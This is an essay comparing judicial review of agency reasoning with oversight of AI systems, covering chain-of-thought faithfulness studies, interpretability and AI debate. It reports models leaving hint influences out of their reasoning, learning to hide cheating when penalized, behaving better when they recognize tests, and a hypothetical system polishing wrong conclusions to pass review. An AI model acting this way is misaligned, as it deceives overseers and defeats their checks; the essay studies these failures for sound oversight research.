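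Two lower courts relied on the affidavits. Justice Thurgood Marshall (1971), in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, dismissed them as "post hoc" rationalizations. He sent the case back for the trial court to review everything that had been before the Secretary at the time of the decision. People writing an affidavit know which objections they have to defeat. A file that officials compiled while still deciding is harder to tailor, and it may contain evidence that no lawyer would volunteer, such as a cheaper route or a memo recording an official's concerns.

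Marshall still allowed some later explanations. If the file did not show what the Secretary had considered, the trial court could question the officials who took part or ask the Secretary for findings, which were to be "viewed critically". If officials had recorded their findings at the time, the challengers would need strong evidence of bad faith before a court would question those officials, so agencies have a reason to do this.

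A fixed file is of little use if outsiders can't see it in time to criticize it. In the Portland Cement case of 1973, EPA had limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material, citing a test at a Pennsylvania plant that had emitted only 0.20 pounds. Manufacturers received the details months after EPA had issued the rule. An engineer then calculated that two of the reported measurements contradicted each other and that the true figure was about 0.40, above the limit. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Leventhal, said it was not competent to decide whether he was right, but it required EPA to answer him. EPA's lawyers had argued that the criticism was irrelevant because the tests were not the main basis for the rule. The court refused to let them disown evidence on which the agency had publicly relied, just as lawyers may not supply a better reason than the one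 the agency gave.

A case about smoked fish shows what happens when a record is both closed and secret. To prevent botulism, the Food and Drug Administration required processors to heat fish to 180°F for half an hour, or to 150°F if the fish was saltier. A whitefish company objected that this would ruin its product. Judge Murray Gurfein recounted in *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977) that the agency had made the rule without disclosing the studies behind it or compiling a record. After the agency sued the company for disobeying the rule, officials put a record together from old files and their own memories.

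The company then tried to show that the agency had relied on experiments in which researchers injected ground fish with millions of bacterial spores, far more than occur in nature. Gurfein agreed with the trial judge that this evidence came too late, since challengers, like agencies, are confined to the record. But the company could not have criticized studies it had never seen. He held the rule invalid for most smoked whitefish, partly because the agency had kept the studies secret and partly because it had left important objections unanswered. Closing the record without early disclosure would have prevented the people best able to find the agency's mistakes from challenging them.

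The disclosure rule has a weaker legal basis than the others. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, argued in 2008 that it was hard to reconcile with the Administrative Procedure Act and with *Vermont Yankee*, which forbids courts to invent procedures. The D.C. Circuit still applies the rule.

### A good argument and a false reason

An agency can follow all of these rules and still give a reason it does not believe, as long as the reason is respectable, recorded at the right time and supported with evidence. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. After challengers sued, Ross added a memo to the record disclosing that he had been considering the question much earlier and had asked whether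 the Justice Department would request it. The challengers demanded the rest of the file, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the documents showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had contacted the attorney general, and the department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

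Chief Justice Roberts was the only justice in both majorities he wrote for. He and four colleagues held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence before Ross. The other four joined him in holding that its only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and in sending the decision back. Roberts wrote that officials may have political motives and additional unstated reasons, but that a court could not accept an explanation that so plainly failed to match what had happened. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy could now delay it by alleging pretext. Roberts agreed that courts should rarely examine a record this extensive.

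The two holdings are consistent because a reviewer can use a reason in two ways. If it is used as evidence of how the decision-maker reached the conclusion, it has to be the real reason. But a reviewer can also check it as an argument for the conclusion, regardless of who thought of it or when. A demographer could test whether a citizenship question would produce better data without knowing Ross's motives. But Ross also had to judge whether the data were worth the risk that fewer households would respond. The judges could not check that judgment as they would a calculation. They deferred to it because Congress had asked him to make it, so the deference was justified only if he had actually weighed voting rights against response rates.

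Courts treat Congress's reasons purely as arguments. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* explains that in this kind of review, a court asks whether the decision-maker could reasonably have justified the action and does not try to discover the legislators' actual reasoning.

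The rules for agencies serve both uses to different degrees. Disclosing data mainly helps people check arguments, since the engineer's objection to the cement test was equally strong whatever EPA's motives were. Limiting review to the original file, as in *Overton Park*, mainly preserves evidence of what the Secretary considered. *Chenery* falls in between, because the agency itself must have adopted the reason, but courts normally accept its word that it believed that reason. The census case was the only one that depended on whether the stated reason was the agency's real one.

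### Keeping a record for an AI system

Suppose an AI system has proposed a threshold for safety evaluations, as in the earlier example, and a reviewer opens a new conversation to ask why it chose that level. The answer will resemble the Memphis affidavits, because the system writes it after the decision and in response to a known doubt. The system may also have no access to the computation that produced the original proposal.

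The company can instead save the instructions, the documents the system opened, the programs it ran and the reasoning it wrote, and store them where the system can't alter them. The record should include abandoned attempts. Someone who runs a system twenty times and submits the most persuasive result has chosen from twenty justifications, even if the record of each run is authentic. If the system later produces a better argument, the reviewer can treat it as a new proposal with its own record.

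A file like this would show if a system had settled on a number before it opened any of the studies it cites, much as the dates in the Commerce Department's documents showed that Ross had made up his mind before he had his stated reason. It would show less about what happened between reading a study and writing a conclusion. The model's chain of thought may not fill that gap, even though the model writes it before the answer and before anyone has objected, because the census case shows that a reason can come before the decision is final and still be false.

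### How often written reasoning names the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early test of this, in which researchers cut a Claude model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If damaging the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on the damaged part.

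The more common test gives the model a known reason to change its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favors it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. These percentages describe models that are now well out of date, but later researchers have kept the test's design.

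Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reviewer who saw it acknowledge so many harmful hints might conclude that it reported its influences well, and then mistake an answer it had taken from a helpful hint for one it had worked out. The answer might still be right and the written solution valid, but the reviewer could infer little from them about whether the model could solve the next puzzle without help.

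*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026) compared models' internal reasoning with the answers that users see, on a larger scale. It tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions from two standard tests, using six kinds of misleading hint. Some hints appealed to the model's tendency to please, while others hid the suggested answer in a visual pattern or in metadata. The analysis covered 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them.

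| Model | Cases | Reasoning and answer diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

The spread between models is more useful to a reviewer than the average. A reviewer who saw only the answers would get a different account from the one in the model's reasoning nearly always with Step-3.5-Flash, but about a fifth of the time with Qwen3.5-27B. A low figure does not prove that the reasoning is true, though, since the answer and the reasoning can both leave out the same cause.

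The study also counted a case as influenced whenever the model's answer matched the hint's wrong option, but some of those matches must be coincidences. A model that gets 30% of four-option questions wrong without a hint, and spreads its mistakes evenly, will choose the hinted option 10% of the time by chance. In those cases, the hint had no influence to report in either text.

These tests probably understate how informative reasoning is on harder work. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so it can leave the hint out of its reasoning and still answer just as well. On a task that takes hundreds of steps, it may need to write down its plan to keep track of it, so a plan to do something forbidden is more likely to appear in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the reasoning to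 detect what a model is doing. Reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor.

Developers can also accidentally make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. If they penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may keep cheating but learn not to mention it.

### Reading the computation itself

Interpretability could provide evidence of a system's reasons that does not depend on what the system chose to write. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing a test. When they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so it had apparently behaved well in tests partly because it recognized them. The researchers learned this by changing the suspected cause instead of asking the model.

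In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, named Anthropic's work on this model as an influence. His team had turned toward tasks that let it test whether its methods helped with safety problems in current models.

Some researchers are building tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. These translations may be wrong, but the system under review did not write them as explanations. A mismatch between a translation and the system's own explanation is therefore informative, as the mismatch between Ross's memo and his staff's documents was. Researchers can measure how often the translations are right by planting causes, as they do with hints. Until they have done so for the kind of decision at issue, a translation gives a reviewer better grounds for raising suspicion than for dismissing it.

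### Human reasons are often rationalizations too

People often fail to give the true reasons for their decisions, so it may seem unfair to demand them from AI systems. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had any effect when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices by drawing on common theories about what causes such choices.

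This is a strong objection to any review that relies on officials or machines to describe their own reasons sincerely. Courts mostly avoid relying on such sincerity. The evidence against Ross came from dates, messages and the conduct of his staff, and the Supreme Court had blocked an order for him to testify. *Chenery* can also achieve much of its purpose when an agency is insincere, because others can criticize the reason it publishes and cite that reason against it later.

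Human rationalizations are easier to detect, however, because judges know what usually influences officials. Anyone reviewing the census decision would have thought to look for a political motive. Researchers use visual patterns among the options as hints to AI systems, but few people reviewing a system's advice would suspect that such a pattern had influenced it. A reviewer who doesn't know which influences to look for can easily accept an explanation that omits the important one.

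A reviewer can, however, rerun an AI system to test the reason it gives. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, because each shopper could make the choice for the first time only once. Suppose the system's explanation is that its proposed threshold depends mainly on how much models help with dangerous biology. The reviewer can change the biology results in the file, rerun the system several times and see whether the threshold moves. If it hardly moves, the stated reason probably didn't determine the threshold, although it may still be a good argument for it.

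## The faults a generalist can find in expert reasoning

An expert's real reasons can still be bad, and a reviewer without the expert's training needs a way to judge them. American judges use hard look review, in which they go through an agency's reasoning step by step and look for faults that a careful outsider can recognize. The leading case concerns a rule about seatbelts.

### The rise and fall of a car safety rule

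In 1966 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set safety standards for cars. The following year the department issued Standard 208, which required seatbelts in every new car, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without any effort on their part. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which hang from the inside of the door and close around the occupant when the door shuts. In 1977 the department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

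Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in which the Department of Transportation had imposed, amended, dropped and reimposed the passive restraint requirement. One early version allowed an "ignition interlock", which kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. The interlock was so unpopular that Congress banned the department from requiring it in 1974. In 1976 the secretary of transportation suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor restored it within months, to take effect with large cars in the 1982 model year, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts.

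A new administration reopened the question in February 1981, citing the car industry's difficulties, and NHTSA rescinded the rule that October. The agency still thought the technology worked. But in 1977 it had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, and they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Drivers could unhook most of these belts once and leave them that way. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and it would not impose costs of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit. It also feared that people would resent paying for useless equipment and turn against safety rules in general. State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the decision in court.

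### What the justices found

All nine justices held that NHTSA had to explain why it had not simply required airbags. If drivers would unhook detachable belts, the agency had a reason to stop accepting those belts, but no reason to doubt airbags, which it still described as effective. Yet "not one sentence" of its statement discussed an airbags-only rule. The manufacturers' lawyers offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices refused to consider reasons the agency had not given. White agreed that an agency need not examine every imaginable alternative, but airbags were different because the existing standard already included them.

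NHTSA had also dismissed "continuous" belts too quickly. These belts do not detach, but they spool out enough slack for a person to climb out. The agency had grouped them with the ignition interlock as features that force people to use belts, and rejected them all because the public might fear being trapped after a crash or rebel as it had against the interlock. But NHTSA had approved a continuous belt from General Motors in 1978 after satisfying itself that people could get out easily, and, unlike the interlock, a continuous belt does not stop a car from starting. The agency could change its mind, White wrote, but it had to explain why. Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, did not join this part of the opinion, though they agreed that NHTSA owed an explanation for continuous belts as well as airbags.

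The Court split 5–4 over the detachable belts. NHTSA had data from cars already on the road showing that drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits used manual belts 34% of the time and automatic ones 84%. The agency declined to generalize from these figures because the cars had interlocks and their buyers had chosen the equipment. White thought judges should be most hesitant to intrude on that sort of question and left it to NHTSA, even though one of his footnotes recorded 70% use in 13,000 Chevettes sold without the interlock.

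White objected instead that the agency had overlooked inertia. People have to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reconnected, protects them on every later trip until they unhook it again. NHTSA's own surveys showed that many people went without belts because they forgot or found them a nuisance, and that between 20% and 50% of motorists wore them some of the time. Those occasional users might well leave an automatic belt connected, and White argued only that the agency had to consider that possibility. Rehnquist answered that NHTSA had acknowledged a probable small increase in belt use and judged it not worth the cost. He added that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently.

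### Four faults and the knowledge each requires

White wrote that a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. A rule is also normally arbitrary if the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it, or is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

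To spot a forbidden factor, a judge has to know the statute and read the agency's stated reasons. *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2016) discusses a 2011 example in which the immigration appeals board decided which deportable residents could ask to stay by comparing the wording of two statutory provisions. The comparison had nothing to do with whether anyone should be deported, and a judge could see this without knowing immigration policy. The test works poorly when an agency hides its reasons, as the Commerce Department did in the census case.

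An omission can be just as easy to find. The airbag alternative was in the agency's own rule, so a reader only had to notice that the explanation didn't mention it. Noticing the omission of inertia also required some familiarity with human habits and the patience to read the surveys. But a generalist has little chance of noticing an omission that only specialists know to look for, unless an opponent of the decision points it out. Judging whether an omitted matter is important can also take expertise.

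To find a contradiction, a judge must compare two statements, such as NHTSA's views of continuous belts in 1978 and 1981, and understand both well enough to know that they concern the same thing. Implausibility is harder to detect because the judge needs some idea of what competent specialists could believe. A generalist will catch only implausible conclusions that conflict with common knowledge or arithmetic. None of the findings against NHTSA depended on implausibility.

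The list does not include wrong estimates. The appeals court had said that belt use would have to rise by 13 percentage points for the standard to justify its cost, and NHTSA could not predict a rise of even 5. White never said what the true figure was. To work it out, a judge would have needed to understand survey design and driver behavior, and then forecast how people would respond to a device most had never used. If the agency had carefully considered every option and predicted a rise of 4 points when the truth was 14, its explanation could still have looked flawless.

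### What happened to the airbag

The rule's later history offers a rare chance to check a veto against events. According to a Justice Department brief, the Transportation Department adopted a new Standard 208 requiring passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in beginning in September 1986. Manufacturers could again choose automatic belts or airbags, because the Transportation Department had now considered an airbags-only rule and rejected it. The requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seatbelt laws by 1989. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017.

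That figure is strong evidence that the agency had left out something important in 1981. It is much weaker evidence that the Court saved those lives, because Congress imposed the airbag mandate and some manufacturers had begun fitting airbags before they had to. The figure doesn't show who was right about detachable belts, the one point on which the justices divided, because it doesn't measure whether drivers would have unhooked them. Early airbags also killed some children and small adults by inflating too forcefully. If the agency had studied an airbags-only rule in 1981, it might have looked into that danger sooner.

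### A test of varying strength

The phrase "hard look" became famous largely through Judge Leventhal's opinion in *Greater Boston Television Corp. v. FCC* (1970), a dispute over a television license. He wanted courts to step in when a combination of "danger signals" suggested that an agency had not taken a hard look at the main problems. His court upheld the license decision. White borrowed the opinion's requirement that an agency changing course supply a "reasoned analysis".

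The Supreme Court explained what this meant in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat a single swear word on live television as indecent after years of tolerating such slips. The justices held, 5–4, that an agency does not have to prove its new policy better than the old one. It must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for the new policy, and it must explain more if its new findings contradict earlier ones or if people have relied on the old policy. This suits a generalist fairly well, because a judge can check whether the agency has quietly contradicted itself without having to decide which policy is better.

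The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus* describes the Supreme Court moving back and forth between strict and deferential review of agency decisions. In 2020 the Court blocked the Department of Homeland Security from ending a program that shielded immigrants brought to the country as children, because the department had not considered ending only part of it. A year later, in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, the justices unanimously let the Federal Communications Commission relax its limits on media ownership. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a court simply ensures the agency has acted within a "zone of reasonableness". The essay suggests that the Court had held President Trump's immigration policies to a stricter standard.

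That may be so, but the two agencies had also acted differently. Homeland Security had ignored an option in its existing policy, much as NHTSA ignored airbags. The communications commission had considered whether its decision would harm minority and female ownership of stations, found little data, and made a prediction. Judges can see from the file that an agency ignored an option, but they would have needed a better prediction to reject the commission's.

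### An unanswered comment

In *Ohio v. EPA*, the smog case, the Supreme Court suspended EPA's plan because a single explanation was missing. EPA's final rule provided that the plan would continue in the remaining states if others dropped out. Justice Gorsuch replied that this showed the agency was aware of the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The Court's suspension covered only the challengers, but EPA then suspended the plan nationwide in November 2024, according to Harvard Law School's timeline.

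EPA gave the explanation before the Court ruled. In March 2024, a month after oral argument, EPA (2024) denied four requests to reconsider the plan. It said that it had set one level of control for each type of plant, and that its method would produce the same obligations for "two states or twenty". A state with dirtier plants had to cut more, but only because of its own plants. EPA also found, by an argument a reader can follow without knowing chemistry, that the plan would not clean the air more than the law required. Even full reductions in every contributing state would not do so, and therefore reductions in fewer states could not either.

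EPA's reply was less direct about ozone levels downwind, which it had also used to find the point past which more spending on controls would bring little further benefit. U.S. Steel argued in its request that the modelling relied on emission cuts in states that had since dropped out of the plan. EPA answered that the law required reasonable controls upwind, not a fixed improvement downwind. The majority may therefore have had a point, though Justice Barrett thought the evidence was strongly against it.

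She also doubted that anyone had raised the objection in time. The closest comment she found came from an industry coalition, which said that EPA would need "a new assessment and modeling of contribution" if it treated the state plans differently than proposed. As she read it, the coalition was complaining that EPA had prejudged those plans. Its sentence did not mention cost thresholds, or states leaving after the rule was final. Gorsuch thought the comments gave EPA enough notice, and pointed to the agency's provision for states dropping out as proof that it had understood the objection. The justices had stated the issue clearly themselves in December 2023, when they told the parties to be ready to discuss whether the controls were reasonable regardless of the number of states.

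The laughing-gas mistake that Reilly and King reported appeared five times in the original Supreme Court opinion, and FindLaw's copy still contains it once. Drafts circulate repeatedly among the justices before publication, but The New Republic's *This Is Why the Supreme Court Shouldn’t Try to Do the EPA’s Job* remarked that no justice or clerk seemed to have caught the mistake.

It was easier to see that the explanation was missing than to judge whether it mattered, because that depended on how EPA had calculated its limits. If Barrett was right about the method, EPA had failed to discuss something that made no difference. A reviewer can therefore stop a sound decision by finding a real gap and overestimating its importance.

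The Court went the other way in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the board for not fully analyzing the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, and its majority opinion gave agencies wide latitude to decide how far such a study must reach. The environmental statute requires agencies only to study a project's effects, so the decision may not carry over to other laws. But the decision gives the expert agency much more control over what counts as an important aspect of the problem. This protects good decisions from trivial objections, and it also lets an agency leave out an awkward subject by defining the problem narrowly.

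### Rational decisions that fail the test

Gersen and Vermeule argue that judges often demand more than a rational decision-maker can supply. They object to the demanding style of review that some lower courts and many law professors have built on *State Farm*. They have little quarrel with the decision itself, which they regard as an outlier for a Supreme Court that nearly always sides with agencies on such questions.

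Gersen and Vermeule give the example of the flat-tailed horned lizard. The law required the Secretary of the Interior to decide whether to list it as threatened, but nobody had a reliable count of the lizards, and the record did not show whether the population was viable. A court that insisted on evidence for the chosen answer would have had to reject either one. They call such a decision "rationally arbitrary" because the Secretary had a good reason to decide but no good reason to prefer either answer.

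They mean what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can credibly assign probabilities to the outcomes. A cautious person might then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and an optimist the option whose best outcome is best. Neither is irrational. In the dispute over detachable belts, if nobody could say how likely a 13-point rise in belt use was, an official who most feared needless deaths would keep the rule, and one who most feared wasting $1 billion would drop it.

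Comparing alternatives also takes time, and nobody can know in advance whether more searching will turn up something better. An agency may sensibly settle for a policy that is good enough, but it then cannot show that it chose the best. Experts may also know things they cannot easily explain to a judge. Gersen and Vermeule predict that a court that keeps demanding reasons in such cases will either leave the agency searching endlessly for them or, more likely, teach it to invent them. They criticize a 2011 appeals court decision that struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder voting, partly because the agency had not tried hard enough to quantify the rule's effects. Those effects depended on how companies and investors would respond to the rule and to one another.

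*State Farm* already gives part of the reply. White accepted that an agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its view. But the agency cannot merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has, and usually why it is acting before looking for more. An agency with good reasons for guessing can meet this demand by saying that it is guessing and why. The Secretary could have written that no count existed, that the deadline had arrived, and that he would rather risk protecting the lizard needlessly than risk losing it.

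In the actual case, the appeals court objected that the Secretary had treated a lack of evidence of decline as evidence that the lizards were surviving. He had claimed to know more than he did. Gersen and Vermeule could answer that courts have taught officials to make such claims by punishing them for admitting ignorance. If so, judges should accept honest admissions of ignorance, but they can still ask for reasons. Gersen and Vermeule themselves require an agency to have some reason for what it does, if only a reason to stop searching, and NHTSA offered none for ignoring airbags.

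Their point about knowledge that experts cannot express is harder to answer. An experienced official's instinct may be better than any argument the official can write down, and a court that insists on the argument will sometimes refuse a good decision. But a judge who accepts unexplained instinct cannot tell it from a guess unless the official has a record of being right.

### An AI's recommendation on ozone

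In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Cary Coglianese applies the arbitrariness test to AI. He asked ChatGPT whether EPA should tighten its ozone standard, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He thinks a court would reject a rule that rested on this answer alone, because officials would not have examined the health evidence or compared alternatives. He also describes a tool that government staff used to find hospital contracts to cancel. It selected contracts whose wording suggested that they did not directly support patient care, and apparently flagged some for critical safety equipment. A reviewer without medical training could see that the tool's method left out what the hospitals would do without the contracted goods and services.

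A bare answer is an easy case, but AI systems can now write the full analysis that Coglianese found missing. Suppose EPA's administrator, a lawyer who cannot redo the health science, asks an AI system for this analysis and receives 300 pages recommending 60. The analysis might contain any of these errors.

| Error | Fault | Would the administrator catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects 55 because factories would have to spend too much | Forbidden factor | Yes, with the knowledge that the Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering cost here |
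| It compares 60 with 70 and never considers 65 | Omission | Yes |
| It does not separate the effects of ozone from those of the hot weather that often comes with it | Omission | Probably only if someone points it out |
| The summary reports harm at 60 in every study, but an appendix lists two studies that found none | Contradiction | Yes, by reading closely |
| It predicts 4 million fewer American deaths a year, when only about 3 million Americans die each year | Implausibility | Yes |
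| It doubles the true effect of ozone and predicts 4,000 fewer deaths instead of 2,000 | None of the four | No |

The last error would affect the whole analysis without any visible sign. The tables would all agree because the system calculated them from the same wrong number, and 4,000 is as believable as 2,000.

The administrator might also refuse a sound analysis. Two chapters may seem to contradict each other because one gives the proposed limit as 60, an eight-hour average, and the other gives it as 80, the corresponding one-hour peak. The system may have left out 65 because the studies it cites had already found clear harm at that level, but failed to say so. In that case, asking for the explanation would be better than refusing the analysis outright.

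A system that knows the four faults can also look for them in its own drafts. Suppose that, of the 1,000 wrong conclusions in the earlier example, 600 contain a visible fault and 400 contain only a bad estimate. A reviewer who catches all 600, and mistakenly refuses 450 right conclusions, leaves an error rate of 4.5% among approvals. If the system expects this review, it may remove every visible fault before submitting its work, along with the unclear passages that led the reviewer to refuse right conclusions. Suppose that fixing the fault leads it to the right answer in half of the 600 cases, and that in the other half it only adds a convincing paragraph and the conclusion stays wrong. The prospect of review has then improved the system's work, because it is wrong 700 times instead of 1,000. But the reviewer now finds nothing to refuse and approves all 10,000 conclusions, so the error rate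 among approvals rises to 7%.

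## Opponents who find the faults for the reviewer

Someone who knows where to look can alert a reviewer even to an error that leaves no visible sign. Courts depend on this. In the cement case, an engineer found the contradiction in EPA's test results, and the judges only had to see that EPA had not answered him.

Federal rulemaking produces many such objections. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. People and companies that the rule harms can then sue, and their lawyers show the judges which comments the agency ignored or answered badly. The agency's lawyers may reply that an objection is trivial, or that the answer is on another page. A judge who would never have thought of an objection can often tell whether a reply addresses it. Hearing both sides also gives some protection against false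 vetoes, because the agency can explain why an apparent gap does not matter.

### Fire alarms and who can afford them

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described the political logic of this arrangement in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Congress could supervise agencies the way police patrol a street, by examining samples of their work for violations. Or it could give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to sue, then wait for complaints, as a city relies on residents to pull fire alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress would usually prefer alarms, because patrols take a lot of time and mostly turn up decisions that no voter minds.

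Outsiders' objections are useful only if someone responds to them. A good comment is expensive to prepare, and the money is wasted if the agency can ignore it. If a court can strike down a rule over an unanswered comment, the agency has to read the comments and outsiders have a reason to write them. In *Participation, Process and Policy* (2017), Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a formal model of comment and judicial review together to argue that review can make policy better informed even when the judges have political preferences of their own.

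Finding and challenging faults costs money, which weakens this check. Cement manufacturers can pay an engineer to recalculate a test, while people who breathe the dust may not know that there was a test. Suppose that 500 of an agency's 1,000 wrong conclusions are too strict on industry and 500 are too lenient. Companies challenge 80% of the first kind, public interest groups challenge 20% of the second, and the courts correct every error that is challenged. The courts then correct 400 errors that hurt companies and 100 that hurt the public. That removes half of all the errors, but four-fifths of those that remain favor industry. An agency can also lose fewer cases by becoming more lenient, without getting more conclusions right.

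Well-funded parties can also raise false alarms. A company that saves money each month a rule is delayed has a reason to attack the rule even if it is sound.

### How an AI debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue over an answer while a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. They called the method debate and meant it mainly for training. Developers would reward the winning system, so if true answers were easier to defend than false ones, training would make systems more honest.

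Suppose a system reports that 1,024 power plants spent $3.1 billion on pollution controls last year, when the true figure is $2.6 billion. A second system, the critic, disputes the total. The first system, the proposer, must then split the plants into two groups of 512 and give a subtotal for each. The reviewer checks that the subtotals add up to $3.1 billion. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, because the correct subtotals add up to $2.6 billion. The critic picks a wrong one, the proposer splits that group in two, and they repeat this until one plant is left after ten rounds. The reviewer then compares the claimed cost with that plant's invoices. In total, the reviewer checks ten sums and one plant's invoices instead of the invoices of all 1,024 plants.

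A proposer who starts with a false total has to include a false number at every stage, and the critic only needs to follow one of them to the end. If the total is true, the proposer can give true subtotals throughout, which leave the critic no error to find. This is the main reason to expect that defending a lie will be harder than exposing it.

Irving and his coauthors also proved the much more general result that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. But the proof assumes that the debaters can solve such problems themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the critic must be able to determine which of the proposer's smaller claims is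 false, and that this can be far harder than inventing the claims. In the power plant example, the critic has to know the true subtotals.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) relaxes this assumption. In its protocols, the number of steps the honest side needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially more. However, these protocols work for a more limited class of problems.

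### Flaws that neither side can locate

Tests with human debaters had already shown a practical form of the difficulty. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

A proposer might defend a wrong ozone limit with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must hold. The critic knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, so some step must fail, but it can't tell which because each step looks 99% likely to be right. The proposer may not know where the error is either. If the reviewer sides with the proposer whenever the critic can't name the bad step, long false arguments will win. If the reviewer rejects every long argument that the critic doubts, a dishonest critic can defeat sound ones.

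*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the critic an easier task. The proposer, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. In the ozone example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being right. The estimator has expressed its doubt without finding the error. If the prover can't find the error either, it has no obviously mistaken estimate to attack.

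The method can fail when the argument is sound, as the same example shows. Suppose each step deserves 99.9%. The chance that all 100 hold is then about 90% instead of 37%, but the estimator is off by less than one percentage point on each step, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of them. The guarantees therefore require stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the researchers' own summary, states that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, dishonest provers still do badly, but honest ones may be unable to win, which leads to more false vetoes.

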